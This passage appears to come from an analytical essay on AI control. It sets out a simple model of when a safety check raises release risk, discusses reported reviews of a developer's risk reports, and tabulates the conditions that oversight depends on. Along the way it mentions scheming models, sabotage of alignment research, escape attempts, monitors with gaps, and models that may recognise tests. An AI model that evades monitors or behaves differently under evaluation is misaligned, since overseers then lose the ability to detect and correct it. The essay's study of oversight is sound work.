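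### When a check is worse than no check

Both Wentworth and Kulveit worry about false assurance, which nuclear inspections in Iraq created before 1991. AI developers' safeguards can create it too. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that for eleven months it had overlooked a gap in one of its classifiers, an automated filter concerning chemical and biological weapons. Human misuse is a different threat from a hostile model, but a year of reports of no problems would be just as misleading if they came from a monitor with a similar gap.

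Suppose a developer checks each new system before release. It releases those that pass and holds back those that fail. Let c be the chance that the check exposes a dangerous system and the developer acts on the result. Let w be the chance that the developer would have held that system back if there had been no check. A dangerous system gets released with probability 1 − w without the check and 1 − c with it. The check therefore makes a disaster more likely when

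w > c

For example, suppose the system has a 30% chance of being dangerous and the check catches half of dangerous systems. If the developer would have released the system anyway, the check cuts the risk of disaster from 30% to 15%. If there was an 80% chance that the developer would have held it back without the check, the check raises the risk from 6% to 15%.

(The calculation leaves out the benefits of releasing a safe system, which may be a good reason to accept some additional risk.)

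This explains why people can agree about the quality of a check and still disagree about whether it helps. Halberstadt expects companies to go ahead regardless, which makes w close to zero, so almost any check is an improvement. People who think unsolved safety problems would otherwise force a company to stop have to assume a much higher w. A check that finds one danger can also miss another. A test for scheming won't catch an honest AI's bad research, so if passing the test makes developers more willing to rely on that research, the test increases the risk Wentworth describes.

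Developers can reduce false assurance by correctly estimating c, the chance that the check catches a dangerous system. In the example, a clean result should lower the probability that the system is dangerous from 30% to about 18%. A developer that wrongly believed its check missed only one dangerous system in twenty would instead lower that probability to 2%. If it was willing to accept a 5% risk, it would release a system that it should have held back. Control research can help developers estimate c because it tests safeguards against models that are trying to defeat them. The estimate of c will still be too high if those models are less capable than the real opponent or don't try as hard.

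### METR's review of Anthropic's assurances

METR's October review of Anthropic's August risk report shows that a company can correctly report low risk without giving overseers much reason for confidence. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also saw examples, missing from the public version, that made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

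Anthropic's argument relies more on the absence of hidden misalignment than on safeguards that would contain it. The company considers it very unlikely that its models have severe, undiscovered misalignment that affects most of their behaviour. If they do have it, the company considers catastrophic harm only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. In an earlier review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) questioned how well the company's alignment assessment could detect problems, partly because the model might recognise tests.

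Supporters of control can take METR's October findings as a reason to improve safeguards before models become more capable. If the risk is low because models' capabilities are limited, that protection will weaken with each generation. The findings also suggest that overseers shouldn't rely entirely on showing that a model is aligned.

For sceptics, the same findings show how false assurance could arise. Anthropic could keep publishing reports that rate the risk as low after the main reason for that rating no longer held, and its methods might not reveal the change. METR's review doesn't show that this has happened. The review also has little bearing on Wentworth's concern, since a model with no hidden goals could still give bad advice about aligning its successors.

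The review was relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it did neither, and the reviewers didn't change any of their conclusions.

METR had much more access for its next assessment, a November review of the risk from AI automating AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also published an *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers advance faster. Outsiders couldn't examine that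 evidence, so they had to rely on METR's judgement for much of the assessment.

### What each position needs

The positions in this dispute rest on different assumptions about the conditions that make oversight work.

| Condition | Control prevents early catastrophes | Control makes AI research trustworthy | Poor research is the main danger (Wentworth) | Small failures are useful warnings (Kulveit) |
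|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | High for the most harmful actions | High for sabotage | Schemers are rare or easy to catch | Outside defences stop most small failures |
| Something to lose | Helps, but isn't essential | Helps, but isn't essential | Doesn't matter if the AI isn't hostile | Doesn't matter, because the warning comes from failures |
| Checkable task | Overseers can recognise dangerous actions | Overseers can recognise bad research | Overseers can't recognise bad research | People can see that an AI caused the harm |
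| Time to respond | Staff can stop the action before the harm is irreversible | Review finishes before anyone relies on the research | Mistakes appear only when it is too late | Enough time between the warning and a catastrophe |
| Will to act | The developer halts dangerous work | The developer rejects doubtful research | Developers go ahead on weak evidence | Accidents prompt action that caught attempts don't |

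The first two columns separate claims that people often combine. Overseers might be able to recognise an escape attempt but not a subtle flaw in a research plan, so control could prevent an early catastrophe without producing trustworthy research. Wentworth's argument is strongest against the claim that control can produce such research. To answer the claim about early catastrophe, he has to argue that early schemers are unlikely or easy to deal with, or that the harm they could do is small compared with what comes later.

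A company's willingness to act may be the hardest condition for researchers to improve. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays Nathan Calvin's criticism that the third version of Anthropic's safety policy abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it couldn't provide enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. A company may have good reasons to avoid a rigid rule, especially if its rivals would continue. But without one, the company can go ahead even if an outside reviewer finds its assurances inadequate.
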